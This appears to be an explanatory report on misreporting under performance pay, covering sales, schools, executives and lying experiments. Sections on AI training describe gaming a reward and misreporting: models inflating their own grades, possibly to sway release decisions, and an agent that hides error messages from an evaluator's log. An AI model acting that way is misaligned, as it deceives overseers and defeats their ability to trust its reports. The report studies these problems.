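# Misreporting when rewards depend on self-reported results

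## What it means to be rewarded on one's own report

A salesperson enters her own sales into her employer's system, and her employer pays her a monthly commission on the total. She can raise her pay by selling more or by entering sales that never happened. Her employer cannot tell, without further checking, whether all the sales in the total are real.

Many occupations share this arrangement. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, by Cadsby, Song and Tapon, lists lawyers and accountants who bill for the hours they record, technicians who charge for repairs they themselves diagnosed as necessary, executives whose pay follows their company's published results, and telephone fundraisers who earn commission on the pledges they report. Governments are in the same position when a donor pays them for each extra child vaccinated and relies on the government's own count. An artificial intelligence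 (AI) model is also in this position, in a looser sense, when its developer trains it on a score that the model's own claims can raise. In all these cases one can ask whether the reward causes false reports, how many, and how much of the falsehood comes from the kind of person or firm that accepts such a reward.

### True performance, the report and the reward

In Cadsby and colleagues' model, a worker produces a true output, *q*, and learns what it is. She then reports *q* + *c*, where *c* is the over-claim, and is paid *P*(*q* + *c*), which depends only on the sum. At a commission of £5 a sale, 40 real sales and 4 invented ones earn £220, the same as 44 real sales. But real sales take effort, while invented ones carry the risk of discovery and perhaps a bad conscience.

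A *performance-contingent reward* is pay, funding or a training reward that rises with measured performance. A *self-reported metric* is a measure of performance whose value the recipient of the reward supplies or can alter. The recipient may be a person, an organisation or an AI model. Because the definition includes values the recipient can alter, a pupil's test score is a self-reported metric for a teacher who can change the answer sheets, even though the testing agency publishes the result.

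A *misreport* is a report that contradicts evidence available to the reporter, whether or not the reporter meant to mislead. A salesperson who types 41 instead of 14, with the order forms on her desk, has misreported even if she made a typo. Leaving out intent makes misreports easier to identify, because researchers can often establish what evidence a person or a program had, but seldom what a person was thinking. The definition also doesn't depend on whether AI models have intentions, which is disputed.

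### Honest error and real distortion

Some false reports are honest errors, not misreports. If a customer signs an order with a forged signature and the salesperson enters the sale in good faith, her figure is wrong, but nothing she saw contradicted it. The same is true of a mechanic who replaces a sound part because a testing instrument gave a faulty reading.

Careless slips, such as typing 41 for 14, count as misreports, but a researcher measuring the reward's effect has to separate them from the rest. Subtracting the misreporting rate under a fixed salary from the rate under commission removes slips that are equally common under both. Pure slips should also favour the reporter about as often as they hurt the reporter, so a surplus of favourable errors needs another explanation. That explanation may not be deliberate lying, since people may recheck a disappointing total more carefully than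 a pleasing one.

A reward can also do damage while every report stays true, by drawing effort towards whatever raises the figure and away from what the figure stands for. This report calls that real distortion. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if a quarter looked likely to end below its profit target. About 80% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% that it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8% agreed that it might alter its accounting assumptions. A company that cuts its research budget and then reports a higher profit has reported correctly, because it did spend less.

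The question was hypothetical, and Graham and colleagues concede that executives may admit to operating decisions more readily than to accounting ones. But their interviews also suggest another reason for the preference. One executive observed that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business. If that is right, stricter checking of reports may push firms from misreporting their results to distorting their operations, and a fall in misreporting would not show that the reward had become harmless.

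Schools provide examples of both. Under No Child Left Behind, a United States law that imposed consequences on schools based on state test results, teachers could learn from past tests which parts of the curriculum were usually covered. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) reports that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers focused on those standards. The pupils did answer those questions correctly, but their scores overstate their command of the rest of the curriculum.

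Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, traced what happened to pupils after teachers changed their test results. The pupils' scores fell below expected levels the following year. The shortfall persisted in reading but not in mathematics, and it seems to have come partly from reduced access to remedial teaching. A misreport can therefore do harm beyond the overpayment, because other people make decisions based on the false figure.

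### Why a higher figure is ambiguous

Suppose the salesperson's employer moves her from a salary to a commission, and her monthly entries rise from 40 to 50. In the notation above, the change in the report equals the change in *q* plus the change in *c*. The employer sees only the total change, and so cannot tell whether the salesperson sold ten more, sold no more and invented ten, or did some combination of the two.

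The employer can find out how many of the extra sales were real by using a second measure that does not affect her pay and that she cannot alter, such as warehouse dispatch records. If dispatches rose from 40 to 46, only six of the ten extra sales were real. The employer also needs the dispatch figures from before the change, since her entries may have exceeded her actual sales even when she was on salary.

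American school testing shows why independent measures are rarely so clean in practice. States run their own yearly tests, which carry consequences for schools. The federal government also tests a sample of pupils in each state through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has far lower stakes. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning that gains on the high-stakes test outpaced gains on the low-stakes one.

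The most recent estimate comes from reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*. They compared two-year changes in state test scores and NAEP scores for the same states, subjects and grades, leaving out intervals in which a state changed its test. Across 327 comparisons between 2015 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years 2019 to 2022, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 standard deviations while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. The gap of about 0.05 is roughly half what earlier studies found in selected states.

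reardon and colleagues list outright cheating among the possible causes of that gap, together with teaching to the test, selective attention to particular pupils, and differences in what the two tests cover. A second test can identify gains that don't carry over to it, but without more detail it can't show how much of those gains came from misreporting, real distortion, or legitimate progress on material that only the state test covers.

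NAEP is also a noisy measure. It typically samples about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade, and Reardon and colleagues put the reliability of its two-year changes since 2015 at 0.38, meaning that only 38% of the variation between states in those changes reflects true differences. The rest is measurement error. A gap in one state over one interval is therefore weak evidence, while an average over hundreds of comparisons is much stronger.

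At the other extreme, a rise can be almost entirely genuine. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, an American company that installs car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to a rate of about $20 per unit installed, with a guaranteed minimum. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that output per worker rose steeply. A company-wide computer system counted each installer's units, so padded reports are an unlikely explanation. Real distortion was the more obvious danger, since an installer in a hurry may fit glass badly. To deal with this, Safelite made the installer of a broken windscreen replace it unpaid and pay for the new glass.

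### Incentive effects and selection effects

A difference in misreporting between two pay schemes can arise in two ways, even when a researcher knows how much misreporting occurs under each.

The *incentive effect* is the change in misreporting when the same person or model moves from one reward scheme to another. For example, a salesperson shows an incentive effect if she kept an accurate record while on salary but starts rounding her totals up once each entry earns commission.

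The *selection effect* is the difference in misreporting that arises because different people or firms end up under different reward schemes. Suppose one shop pays salaries and another pays commission on sales that staff record themselves. People who don't mind padding their totals apply to the second shop, and scrupulous colleagues who resent losing out to them leave it. The second shop ends up with more false entries even though no individual has changed their behaviour.

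Selection can matter only if people differ, and the evidence suggests they do. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the monitoring of call-centre employees and found that a significant fraction behaved as "rational cheaters", who shirk when they gain more from it than they lose. According to Cadsby and colleagues' summary of the study, others did not cheat more when monitoring was weaker.

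Lazear's windscreen data show how far apart the two effects can lie, although they concern output and absence and not false reports. Comparing all workers on piece rates with all workers on hourly wages, he put the gain in output at 36%. Comparing each installer with himself before and after the switch, he put it at 20%. That second figure is the incentive effect, and Lazear attributed the remainder to productive workers staying longer and to better recruits. (Both figures are coefficients on the logarithm of output. As ordinary percentages they come to about 43% and 22%, which probably explains most of the distance between the 36% and the 44% in the version that Lazear published in 2000.)

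The drop in paid sick leave at the same company, by contrast, came mostly from turnover. Sick hours fell by almost 60% after the switch to piece rates, but they hardly changed for any given worker. Workers who took a lot of sick leave left, and the company hired people who took little. Someone who looked only at the company totals would wrongly conclude that piece rates lead people to come to work more often.

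If the incentive effect dominates, a firm can reduce false reports by changing how it pays its current staff, but if selection dominates, the same change will do little until the staff turn over. Selection does not necessarily increase misreporting, because commission may attract capable salespeople who earn enough from real sales to have little reason to invent more.

### How a training reward resembles pay

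A language model is a program that generates text. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine how likely each possible continuation is. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has the model's outputs scored and uses the scores to adjust the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The *grader* is the person, program or model that assigns the score, which serves as the reward. An *AI agent* is a language model that can act through other software, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. It receives the results of its actions and continues until it writes a final report of what it has done. If the grader relies on that report and ignores the record of the agent's actions, the report is a self-reported metric.

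Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used one of the simplest versions of the procedure. In each of 500 rounds the model generated a response to a task and the training program obtained a reward, *r*, for it. The program subtracted a running average of earlier rewards, *b*, and adjusted the parameters roughly in proportion to

(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(response),

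where *p*(response) is the probability that the model gave to its own response, and ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters must move to raise that probability. With a running average of 0.6, a response that scores 0.9 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.3 becomes less likely.

Reward in training resembles pay in that there are two ways to increase it. Africa and Ting point out that training can raise the score of a model that writes summaries by improving the summaries (*q*) or by changing whatever produces the score (*c*). The second way is most open when the model grades its own work and the grade is the reward, but it exists whenever a claim in the output can sway the grader.

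A sales commission works because the salesperson knows about it beforehand and wants the money, whereas a training reward arrives after the response and works by altering the model's parameters. The model need not know about the reward or want it. Saying that training "paid" a model for a false claim means that training made similar claims more likely.

The update above can only strengthen something that the model already does at least occasionally, whereas a salesperson can think of a trick on her first day under a new scheme. She also loses her reason to pad her reports if she returns to a salary, but a model's parameters stay altered after training ends, so the habit can persist in use without further rewards. Finally, people can take or leave a job because of how it pays, while models do not choose their rewards. If an experimenter trains identical copies of one model under two different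 rewards, any systematic difference between the results is therefore an incentive effect.

A model could still respond to a reward in advance, much as an employee does. If a developer describes the grading rule in the model's instructions, the model's behaviour may shift at once with no change to its parameters. Africa and Ting also caution that models with more information about their own situation might inflate their grades to influence decisions about their release, even if no reward depended on the grade. Their experiments did not test for this.

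### The kinds of evidence

Formal models show when a false report benefits the person making it, but they cannot measure how reluctant people are to lie. Experiments can. Randomly assigning participants to pay schemes keeps their own choice of scheme from biasing the comparison, and an experimenter who counts the true output can observe each over-claim directly. However, the sums are usually small and the setting artificial.

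Research on executives involves large rewards and real consequences. It often measures misreporting by counting accounting restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. These counts leave out misreports that nobody detected. Companies also do not assign pay packages at random, so it is hard to tell whether pay caused the misreporting. Evidence from public programmes is most informative when there is a second source to compare with the official figures, such as a household survey of vaccinations.

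Training experiments with AI models allow the tightest control over the reward, but they often use small models. Africa and Ting, for example, used two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Comparisons between agents' final reports and the logs of their work cover more capable systems doing more realistic tasks. These comparisons can show how often reports are false, but they can show that the reward is the cause only if the researchers also vary it.

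## Theory: when a reward for a report produces false reports

### A worker who can work or inflate

Economists study the salesperson's choice with models small enough to solve by hand. In a simple one, she chooses an amount of effort, *e*, which produces *e* units of real output. She also chooses an amount of inflation, *m*, which adds *m* units to her report and nothing to her output. (These correspond to *q* and *c* in the earlier notation, except that output now depends only on effort.) Her employer sees only the total and pays her a fixed wage, *w*, plus a rate, *b*, for each unit she reports:

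pay = *w* + *b*(*e* + *m*).

Effort costs her *e*²/2 and inflation costs her *km*²/2, both measured in money. Each additional unit of either costs more than the last. The number *k* reflects whatever makes lying costly, such as the trouble of forging orders or a bad conscience.

One more unit of effort earns her *b* and costs her *e*, so she works until *e* = *b*. One more unit of inflation also earns her *b* but costs her *km*, so she inflates until *m* = *b*/*k*. A higher rate therefore raises real and invented output in the same proportion. The false share of her report is 1/(1 + *k*) whatever the rate, so cutting the rate reduces the number of invented units but leaves the report just as unreliable.

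Now suppose that a real unit is worth £1 to the employer and an invented one is worth nothing. The salesperson takes the job only if her pay covers her costs. The employer can recover what it pays for invented units by offering a lower fixed wage, but it still has to compensate her for the cost of inventing them, and that cost is pure waste. Its profit is

*e* − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2 = *b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*).

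This profit changes with *b* at the rate 1 − *b* − *b*/*k*, so the employer maximizes it by setting *b* = *k*/(1 + *k*), where the rate is zero.

| Cost of lying | Rate *b* | Real output | Inflation | Report | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *k* = 4, best rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| *k* = 4, full rate | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| *k* = 1, best rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
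| *k* = 1, full rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If nobody could lie, the employer would pay the full £1 a unit. Paying that rate when lying is possible would be a small mistake if *k* = 4, but if *k* = 1 it wipes out the profit, because the salesperson puts as much into inventing sales as into making them. Rewards should be weak where lying is easy, because each increase in the rate then produces more inflation for the same gain in effort. At the best rate for each *k*, the reported total is always 1, so an employer who looked only at that total could not tell a salesperson with *k* = 4 from one with *k* = 1.

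*On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar arrangement in a laboratory. Workers in groups of four could inflate their recorded contributions by choosing an option that froze their screens for 30 seconds, which took time away from work. They spent 13.8% of their time with frozen screens when pay followed recorded contributions, compared with 2.0% when each took an equal share of what the group produced. Real output was 28.7% higher under equal shares. When workers could not inflate their contributions, real output was higher when pay followed recorded contributions. In a second experiment, managers who set the pay themselves tied it less closely to recorded performance when workers could inflate.

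The squared cost of lying implies, implausibly, that everyone inflates at least a little, because the first small lie costs almost nothing. Cadsby and colleagues instead allow for people who feel a jolt of guilt at any lie, however small. Suppose that a salesperson with *k* = 1 bears an extra fixed cost of 0.2 if she lies at all. At a rate of 0.5, her best lie would gain her only 0.125 before that fixed cost, so she reports truthfully. At a rate of 0.8, it would gain her 0.32, so she jumps from no inflation to 0.8 units. An experiment with weak rewards could therefore find no effect on such a person even if stronger rewards would lead her to lie.

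### Targets, caps and curves

A constant rate gives people the same reason to inflate their results at every level of output, but many bonus schemes do not pay a constant rate. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a common design in which a manager's pay stays flat until results reach about 80% of budget. Pay jumps at that point, rises until results reach about 120%, and then stays flat again.

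A manager at 78% of budget can gain a large bonus by adding a little to the reported figure. A manager at 50% has no hope of the bonus, so he gains nothing by inflating this year's figure. He does better to bring future costs forward and postpone revenue, which makes this year look worse but next year's bonus easier to reach. A manager who has reached the upper limit of the bonus has a similar reason to hold results back. Targets can therefore produce understatement as well as overstatement, and a study that tests only for inflated figures will miss part of the effect.

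Jensen's cases include both misreporting and distorted business decisions. Managers at one equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales within the quarter, then finished them there at extra expense. In another case, managers shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as their product and recorded them as sales. Targets also give managers a reason to submit false forecasts, since a low forecast leads to an easy target. A regional sales chief at a drinks company underpredicted demand to beat the prediction, and his region ran out of its main product over a holiday season.

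Jensen's remedy is to make pay rise linearly with performance, so that the bonus for a given result does not depend on the target. He also rejects pay that rises faster at higher levels of performance, because managers can then gain by shifting results between years even if total performance suffers. In his example, a manager earns $12,000 for meeting the budget, $10,000 for reaching 80% of it and $20,000 for reaching 120%. Two years on budget earn $24,000, while a year at 80% followed by a year at 120% earns $30,000.

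When pay rises linearly with reported results, people have no reason to understate their forecasts, but they can still gain by overstating their results. Jensen concedes this, and the only remedies he offers are good controls and heavy penalties. Cadsby and colleagues show that theory alone cannot determine whether targets or piece rates produce more lying.

Suppose a salesperson is paid either a £100 bonus for reaching 50 sales or a piece rate of £2 a sale, and that her guilt about lying is equivalent to losing £5 plus £3 for each invented sale. If she has made 47 sales, inventing three more brings guilt equivalent to losing £14. She would gain £100 under the bonus but only £6 under the piece rate, so she lies only under the bonus. If she has made 10 sales, she would have to invent 40 to earn the bonus, with guilt equivalent to losing £125, so she reports truthfully under both schemes. If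 her guilt per invented sale falls to £1, then with 47 real sales she still invents three under the bonus, but under the piece rate she now benefits from inventing any number above five, and each additional one increases the benefit.

Not all formal models favour linear pay. *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation* (Guttman, Marinovic and Beyer, 2014) models a manager who knows his own productivity before the firm hires him and can manipulate reported earnings at a cost. The best contract in the model is convex, meaning that pay rises faster at higher reported earnings, which is the shape Jensen warns against. This disagreement with Jensen matters because the firm in the model has to deal with differences between managers as well as motivate the one it hires.

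### The chance of detection

So far *k* has lumped the risk of discovery together with conscience. Separating them gives a simple condition. A misreport pays when

gain > (chance of detection × penalty) + personal cost of lying.

Suppose a manager can earn an extra £1,000 by inventing sales. Auditors have a 10% chance of catching him, and the penalty, including repayment, is £5,000, so his expected penalty is £500. If he would give up £300 to avoid the guilt of lying, the total is £800, which is less than the £1,000 he gains, so he lies. At a 15% chance of detection, the total rises to £1,050 and lying would leave him worse off. He benefits from lying only if the chance of detection is below 14%. For a colleague who would give up £600 to avoid the guilt, that threshold is 8%, so the colleague would report honestly at a 10% chance of detection.

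This arithmetic treats a 10% chance of losing £5,000 as equal to a certain loss of £500. Someone who dislikes risk would need a larger gain. The manager's decision also depends on what they believe the chance is, which may be far from the true chance.

Detection may also depend on the size of the lie. In Corgnet and colleagues' second experiment, managers could watch recorded output in real time, and workers who inflated their output mostly did so by the smallest possible amount. Small exaggerations raised their pay, while larger ones lowered it. Closer monitoring may therefore reduce the size of lies more than the number of people who lie.

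### Why share options change the risk

For a chief executive, the penalty for misreporting includes any fall in the value of his own shares when it is discovered. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, cite an estimate that companies lose 38% of their market value on average because of enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator.

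A stock option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, can shield its holder from part of that loss. Suppose that a share trades at £10, that misreporting would lift it to £12, and that discovery would cut it to £6. One executive holds options to buy at £2 and another holds options to buy at £10. If the misreport succeeds, exercising an option brings each of them £2 more than it would have brought before. If it fails, the first executive's option falls from £8 to £4, while the second's had no exercise value to lose. At even odds the first expects to lose £1 an option and the second to gain £1. (The second does lose the chance of profiting from a later rise, so his protection is only partial.)

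Researchers summarise such holdings with two numbers. *Delta* is how much a manager's wealth changes when the share price rises, and *vega* is how much that wealth changes when the share price becomes more volatile. The first executive has a relatively high delta and low vega, and the second has the reverse.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, a high delta could make a cautious manager more or less likely to misreport, because it increases both what he gains if the share price rises and what he loses if it falls. A high vega always encourages misreporting, because it makes the risk that misreporting adds less unwelcome. These predictions depend on misreporting making the shares riskier. If it raised the price without adding risk, a higher delta would encourage it and vega would have no effect.

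### Whether a contract should prevent all lying

In the effort-and-inflation model, the employer can eliminate inflation only by setting the rate to zero. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies when a contract can rule out false reports without giving up so much. In its model, a party that dislikes risk and has an uncertain income contracts with a party that is indifferent to risk and whose income is certain. The party with the uncertain income can falsify the outcome at a cost.

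An insurer and a farmer fit that description. Suppose the farmer gives up part of a good harvest in return for help after a bad one, and that hiding £1 of crop costs him 30p. If the contract takes no more than 30p of each extra pound, he gains nothing by hiding any. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that prevents falsification has terms that stay constant over the lowest outcomes and then rise less than one for one with the outcome. Preventing false reports leaves the farmer with more of the risk he wanted to shed.

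Preventing every false report is not always worthwhile. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though none at the highest outcomes. Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, study managers whose effort and true earnings are both hidden. They find that no contract based on reported earnings can lead such a manager both to maximise profit and to report it honestly, so an efficient contract allows some manipulation. Likewise, the best rate for *k* = 4 in the table leaves a fifth of the report false.

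*An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation* (Goldman and Slezak, 2006) applies this reasoning to pay in company stock. Such pay leads managers to work harder, but also to divert company resources into misrepresenting the company's performance. A company that considers only effort when deciding how strong to make its incentives would therefore overlook the resources lost to misrepresentation.

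### How much readers can undo

If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, readers could subtract it. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) showed why readers cannot do this when they do not know how much a manager wants to move the share price. Nguyen (2015) sets out their model step by step in *Reporting Bias*.

The manager privately learns the company's earnings and adds a bias to them. He gains *x* for each £1 on the share price and bears a cost of *c* × bias²/2. Investors know the average and the spread of *x* across managers but not this manager's value. They subtract the average bias from the report and multiply what is left by a weight, β, which measures how much they trust it. In equilibrium the manager's bias is β*x*/*c*, and

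β = *V* / (*V* + *N* + (β/*c*)² *X*),

where *V* is the variance of the company's value, *N* is the variance of the noise in its true earnings, and *X* is the variance of *x*.

Let *V* = 1, *N* = 0 and *c* = 1, and let *x* have an average of 2 and a variance of 4. Then β = 0.5 solves the equation, and the average bias is 1. Suppose three managers' companies have each earned 1 more than expected. The manager with *x* = 0 reports 1, investors subtract 1, and his share price does not move. The manager with *x* = 2 reports 2, and his share price rises by 0.5. The manager with *x* = 4 reports 3, and his share price rises by 1. To protect themselves, investors subtract the average bias from every report, including the honest manager's, so the manager who exaggerates most gets the largest rise.

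If investors knew each manager's *x*, they would remove the bias exactly, and all three prices would rise by 1. Managers with a positive *x* would still inflate their reports, because investors would expect it and mark down an honest report, but they would gain nothing by it. A larger penalty for lying also helps readers. Doubling *c* to 2 raises β from 0.5 to about 0.68.

### Training on feedback from people who see part of the work

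A related problem arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Evaluators compare pairs of a model's outputs, a program learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the training reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what such training favours when the evaluators see only part of what the model did.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while a human evaluator reads its log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a failure with a hidden error at −6. When the log contains nothing about the installation, she thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped it or hid a failure. She therefore values that log at −3 and prefers it to one that shows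 an error, although a hidden failure is worse than a visible one. She would prefer the log with the error only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

A way of behaving has a true value and an apparent value, which is how good it looks to the evaluator given what she sees and believes. Training on her choices maximises the apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best differs from the one that is truly best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the work by more than she would under the best behaviour, and it looks better to her as a result. In *overjustification*, the model reduces her underestimation of its work but makes the work itself worse, for example by filling the log with detail that she would rather not read.

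The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The evaluator chooses by expected value under her beliefs, more reliably the larger the difference.
- The training procedure treats her as if she saw everything, and it has unlimited comparisons to learn from.
- The same events always produce the same observations.
- What she sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions.

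The last assumption matters most for self-reported metrics, because it excludes an agent that tells the evaluator how things went. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing, but leave that case out of the analysis. The theorem therefore covers hidden evidence and applies to false claims only by analogy. It also describes the best solution to the training problem, not how close a real training run would get to it.

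Correcting for the evaluator's blind spots helps only sometimes. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which they gave the training procedure an exact account of what the simulated evaluator believed. The procedure found the truly best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a version of the installation example, the agent still hid its errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to determine what she wanted.

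### What the models leave to measurement

A researcher who can count true output can use the effort-and-inflation model to estimate the cost of lying. For example, if 20% of reported output is false, *k* = 4. But the estimate depends on the model's squared cost of lying, and it fails for people who never lie below some threshold.

The chance of detection is harder to estimate, because a company with few corrections to its accounts may have honest managers or weak auditors.

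The models also do not specify who accepts which contract. Take two equally productive salespeople, one with *k* = 1 and the other with *k* = 4. One shop pays 0.5 a unit, and a second pays 0.8 but has a fixed wage 0.3 lower. After subtracting the costs of effort and of inflating reports, the higher rate is worth 0.39 more to the first salesperson and 0.24 more to the second. Only the first, who finds it easier to inflate reports, gains enough to make up for the lower fixed wage and moves to the second shop.

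Inflation is then 0.8 in the high-rate shop and 0.125 in the other, a gap of 0.675. Moving the first salesperson between the shops changes her inflation by 0.3. This is her incentive effect, and the remaining 0.375 of the gap is attributed to selection. Moving the second salesperson changes his inflation by only 0.075, which leaves 0.6 for selection. Even with perfect data, the split between incentive and selection depends on whose behaviour the researcher measures.

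## Experiments that assign people to a pay scheme

In the example of the two shops, the salespeople chose where to work, so the gap in false reports combined the effect of the pay with differences between the people each shop attracted. An experimenter can remove that choice by assigning the pay at random. If a coin toss assigns each of 200 salespeople to either a commission or a salary, the two groups should contain similar shares of scrupulous people, habitual liars and gifted sellers. A difference in false reports too large to be due to chance then has to come from the pay.

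The difference in misreporting between the two groups is an average. Nobody works under both schemes at once, so the experimenter cannot tell whether everyone on commission exaggerated their results a little or a few people exaggerated a lot. The comparison also holds only if people stay in the scheme they were randomly assigned to. If scrupulous people leave when they hear about the commission, the difference will partly reflect who stayed.

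The experimenter must also know what honest reports would look like. They can count real output without the participants noticing, or use a task whose results depend on chance, so that the expected distribution of honest reports is known.

### A die that nobody else sees

In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked participants to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of one to five earned that many Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing. The experimenters never learned whether any particular person had lied, but they knew honest reports of a fair die would divide about equally among the six numbers.

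Suppose that 600 people take part, so that about 100 roll each number. If only 40 people report a six, then about 60 of the 100 who rolled one lied, and 40% told the truth when it cost them most. If 200 people report a five, then about 100 of the 500 who rolled something else claimed the best result, which is 20%. The remaining liars held back and claimed a middling number such as a three or a four. (These sums assume that nobody reports a number worth less than the one they rolled.)

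The invented counts roughly match those in the real experiment. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, found that about 40% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Results elsewhere vary widely. Some studies they reviewed found close to 70% of people fully honest, while a large 2019 meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues put the rate of cheating at about 50% across the common types of lying experiment.

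*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people took only about a quarter of the gain that lying offered. Raising the stakes by as much as 500 times made little difference.

The weak response to stakes fits poorly with the effort-and-inflation model, in which doubling the rate doubles the inflation. People may feel worse about lying for £50 than for 10p, which would offset some of the larger gain. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Wanting to be seen as honest may explain why some people lie by reporting a middling number, since a report of five looks suspicious however much it pays.

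A die roll involves no work, so participants cannot respond to a reward by producing more. To compare pay schemes, researchers need a task with real output.

### Targets, piece rates and tournaments

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, asked people to make words from jumbled letters and let them report how many they had made. People given a target lied more about their output than people paid a lump sum and asked to do their best, even when reaching the target earned them no money. Some of the misreporting under a bonus scheme may therefore come from the target rather than the reward.

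Cadsby and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare three ways of paying for performance. Their 158 participants, business and economics students at a Canadian university, had one minute in each of seven paid rounds to make words from a set of letters. The piece rate was $0.40 a word. The target scheme paid $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, the same as the piece rate for nine words. The tournament paid $3.60 for each round in which a participant's result reached the 85th percentile of the group.

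Another participant then used a word list and a dictionary to mark each workbook. The original participant could correct the marking. They then wrote down a total for each round and put the workbook, without its cover, into a sealed box. Participants had no reason to think anyone could link the workbooks to the totals, but the last, unpaid round used a different set of letters for each person, which let the researchers match them.

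| Per person, over seven rounds | Target | Piece rate | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words made | 43.8 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Words over-claimed | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Over-claimed at least once | 54% | 33% | 32% |
| Over-claimed by overruling a correct marking | 46% | 25% | 26% |

Real output hardly differed between the schemes, but people claimed almost three times as many false words under the target. Careless mistakes cannot account for much of this, because subtracting the words that people forgot to claim lowers the figure under the target only from 4.3 to 4.0.

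Participants also lied more often when they had nearly reached the target. For each additional word they were short, the odds of a false claim that earned the bonus fell by more than three-quarters. This agrees with Schweitzer and colleagues' earlier finding and with the theory of targets. However, participants were not randomly assigned to near misses, and those who come close may differ in other ways from those who fall far short.

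About a quarter of the words that people on the target scheme claimed beyond what a correct marking would give them could not have affected their pay, because the total stayed below nine or had already passed it. Without those words, and counting only rounds in which a lie could raise pay, people over-claimed 0.50 words a round under the target and 0.18 under the piece rate, a narrower gap at the edge of statistical significance. However, a single participant made 38 of the 79 false claims under the piece rate, while many people over-claimed under the target. Leaving out the largest over-claimer in each group would cut the piece-rate average to about 0.8 words but the target average only to about 3.8.

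Cadsby and colleagues ran only one session for each scheme, so anything peculiar to a session, such as a remark everyone overheard, would look like an effect of the pay. They also had no group on a fixed wage, so their experiment can rank the three schemes but cannot show how much more misreporting each produces than a fixed wage would.

### The same money as a bonus or a penalty

Contracts that pay the same amounts can lead different numbers of people to lie. Nichol (2019), in *The Effects of Contract Framing on Misconduct and Entitlement*, gave business students 15 minutes to answer 30 hard multiple-choice questions. One group had a salary of $10 and a $5 bonus for a score of at least 25. The other had a salary of $15 and a $5 penalty for a score below 25. Participants saw their true score on a computer and were asked to report it, with an assurance that nobody would catch them if they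 lied.

Only one of 99 students reached 25. Among the other 98, 9 of 49 misreported under the bonus and 18 of 49 under the penalty. The difference of 18 percentage points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 36 points.

Nichol attributes the difference to entitlement. People told they have $15 feel the money is already theirs, and find it easier to justify a lie that keeps it. Participants under the penalty agreed more strongly that they deserved the full $15, and those who felt this way misreported more. But they answered these questions after reporting their scores, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

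Half of the students learned before the test that they would be able to lie. They worked about as long as the others and scored about as well, so they did not appear to lie instead of trying. The questions may have been too hard to reveal such an effect, since almost no one could have scored 25.

True scores averaged just under 15, about ten short of the target of 25, and did not predict who lied. This does not fit well with the finding that people are most likely to lie when they fall just short of a target. The explicit promise that nobody would be caught may explain the difference, because a student who believes it risks nothing by making a large claim. Most of those who misreported claimed more than 25, although 25 would have earned the full sum.

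### A night's work in a call centre

In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) studied the question outside the laboratory. They hired 81 people in Chicago to telephone possible donors for a charity during one shift of two and a half hours. Workers learned their pay scheme only after they arrived, so they could not turn down the job because of it.

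Sixteen workers earned a fixed $12 an hour. Another sixteen competed in pairs, earning $8 an hour, or $16 for whoever reported more in donation pledges. A third group of 32 competed for the same $8 difference but received a surprise raise, so that the loser earned $16 an hour and the winner $24. (The other 17 chose their own scheme, which lets selection back in.)

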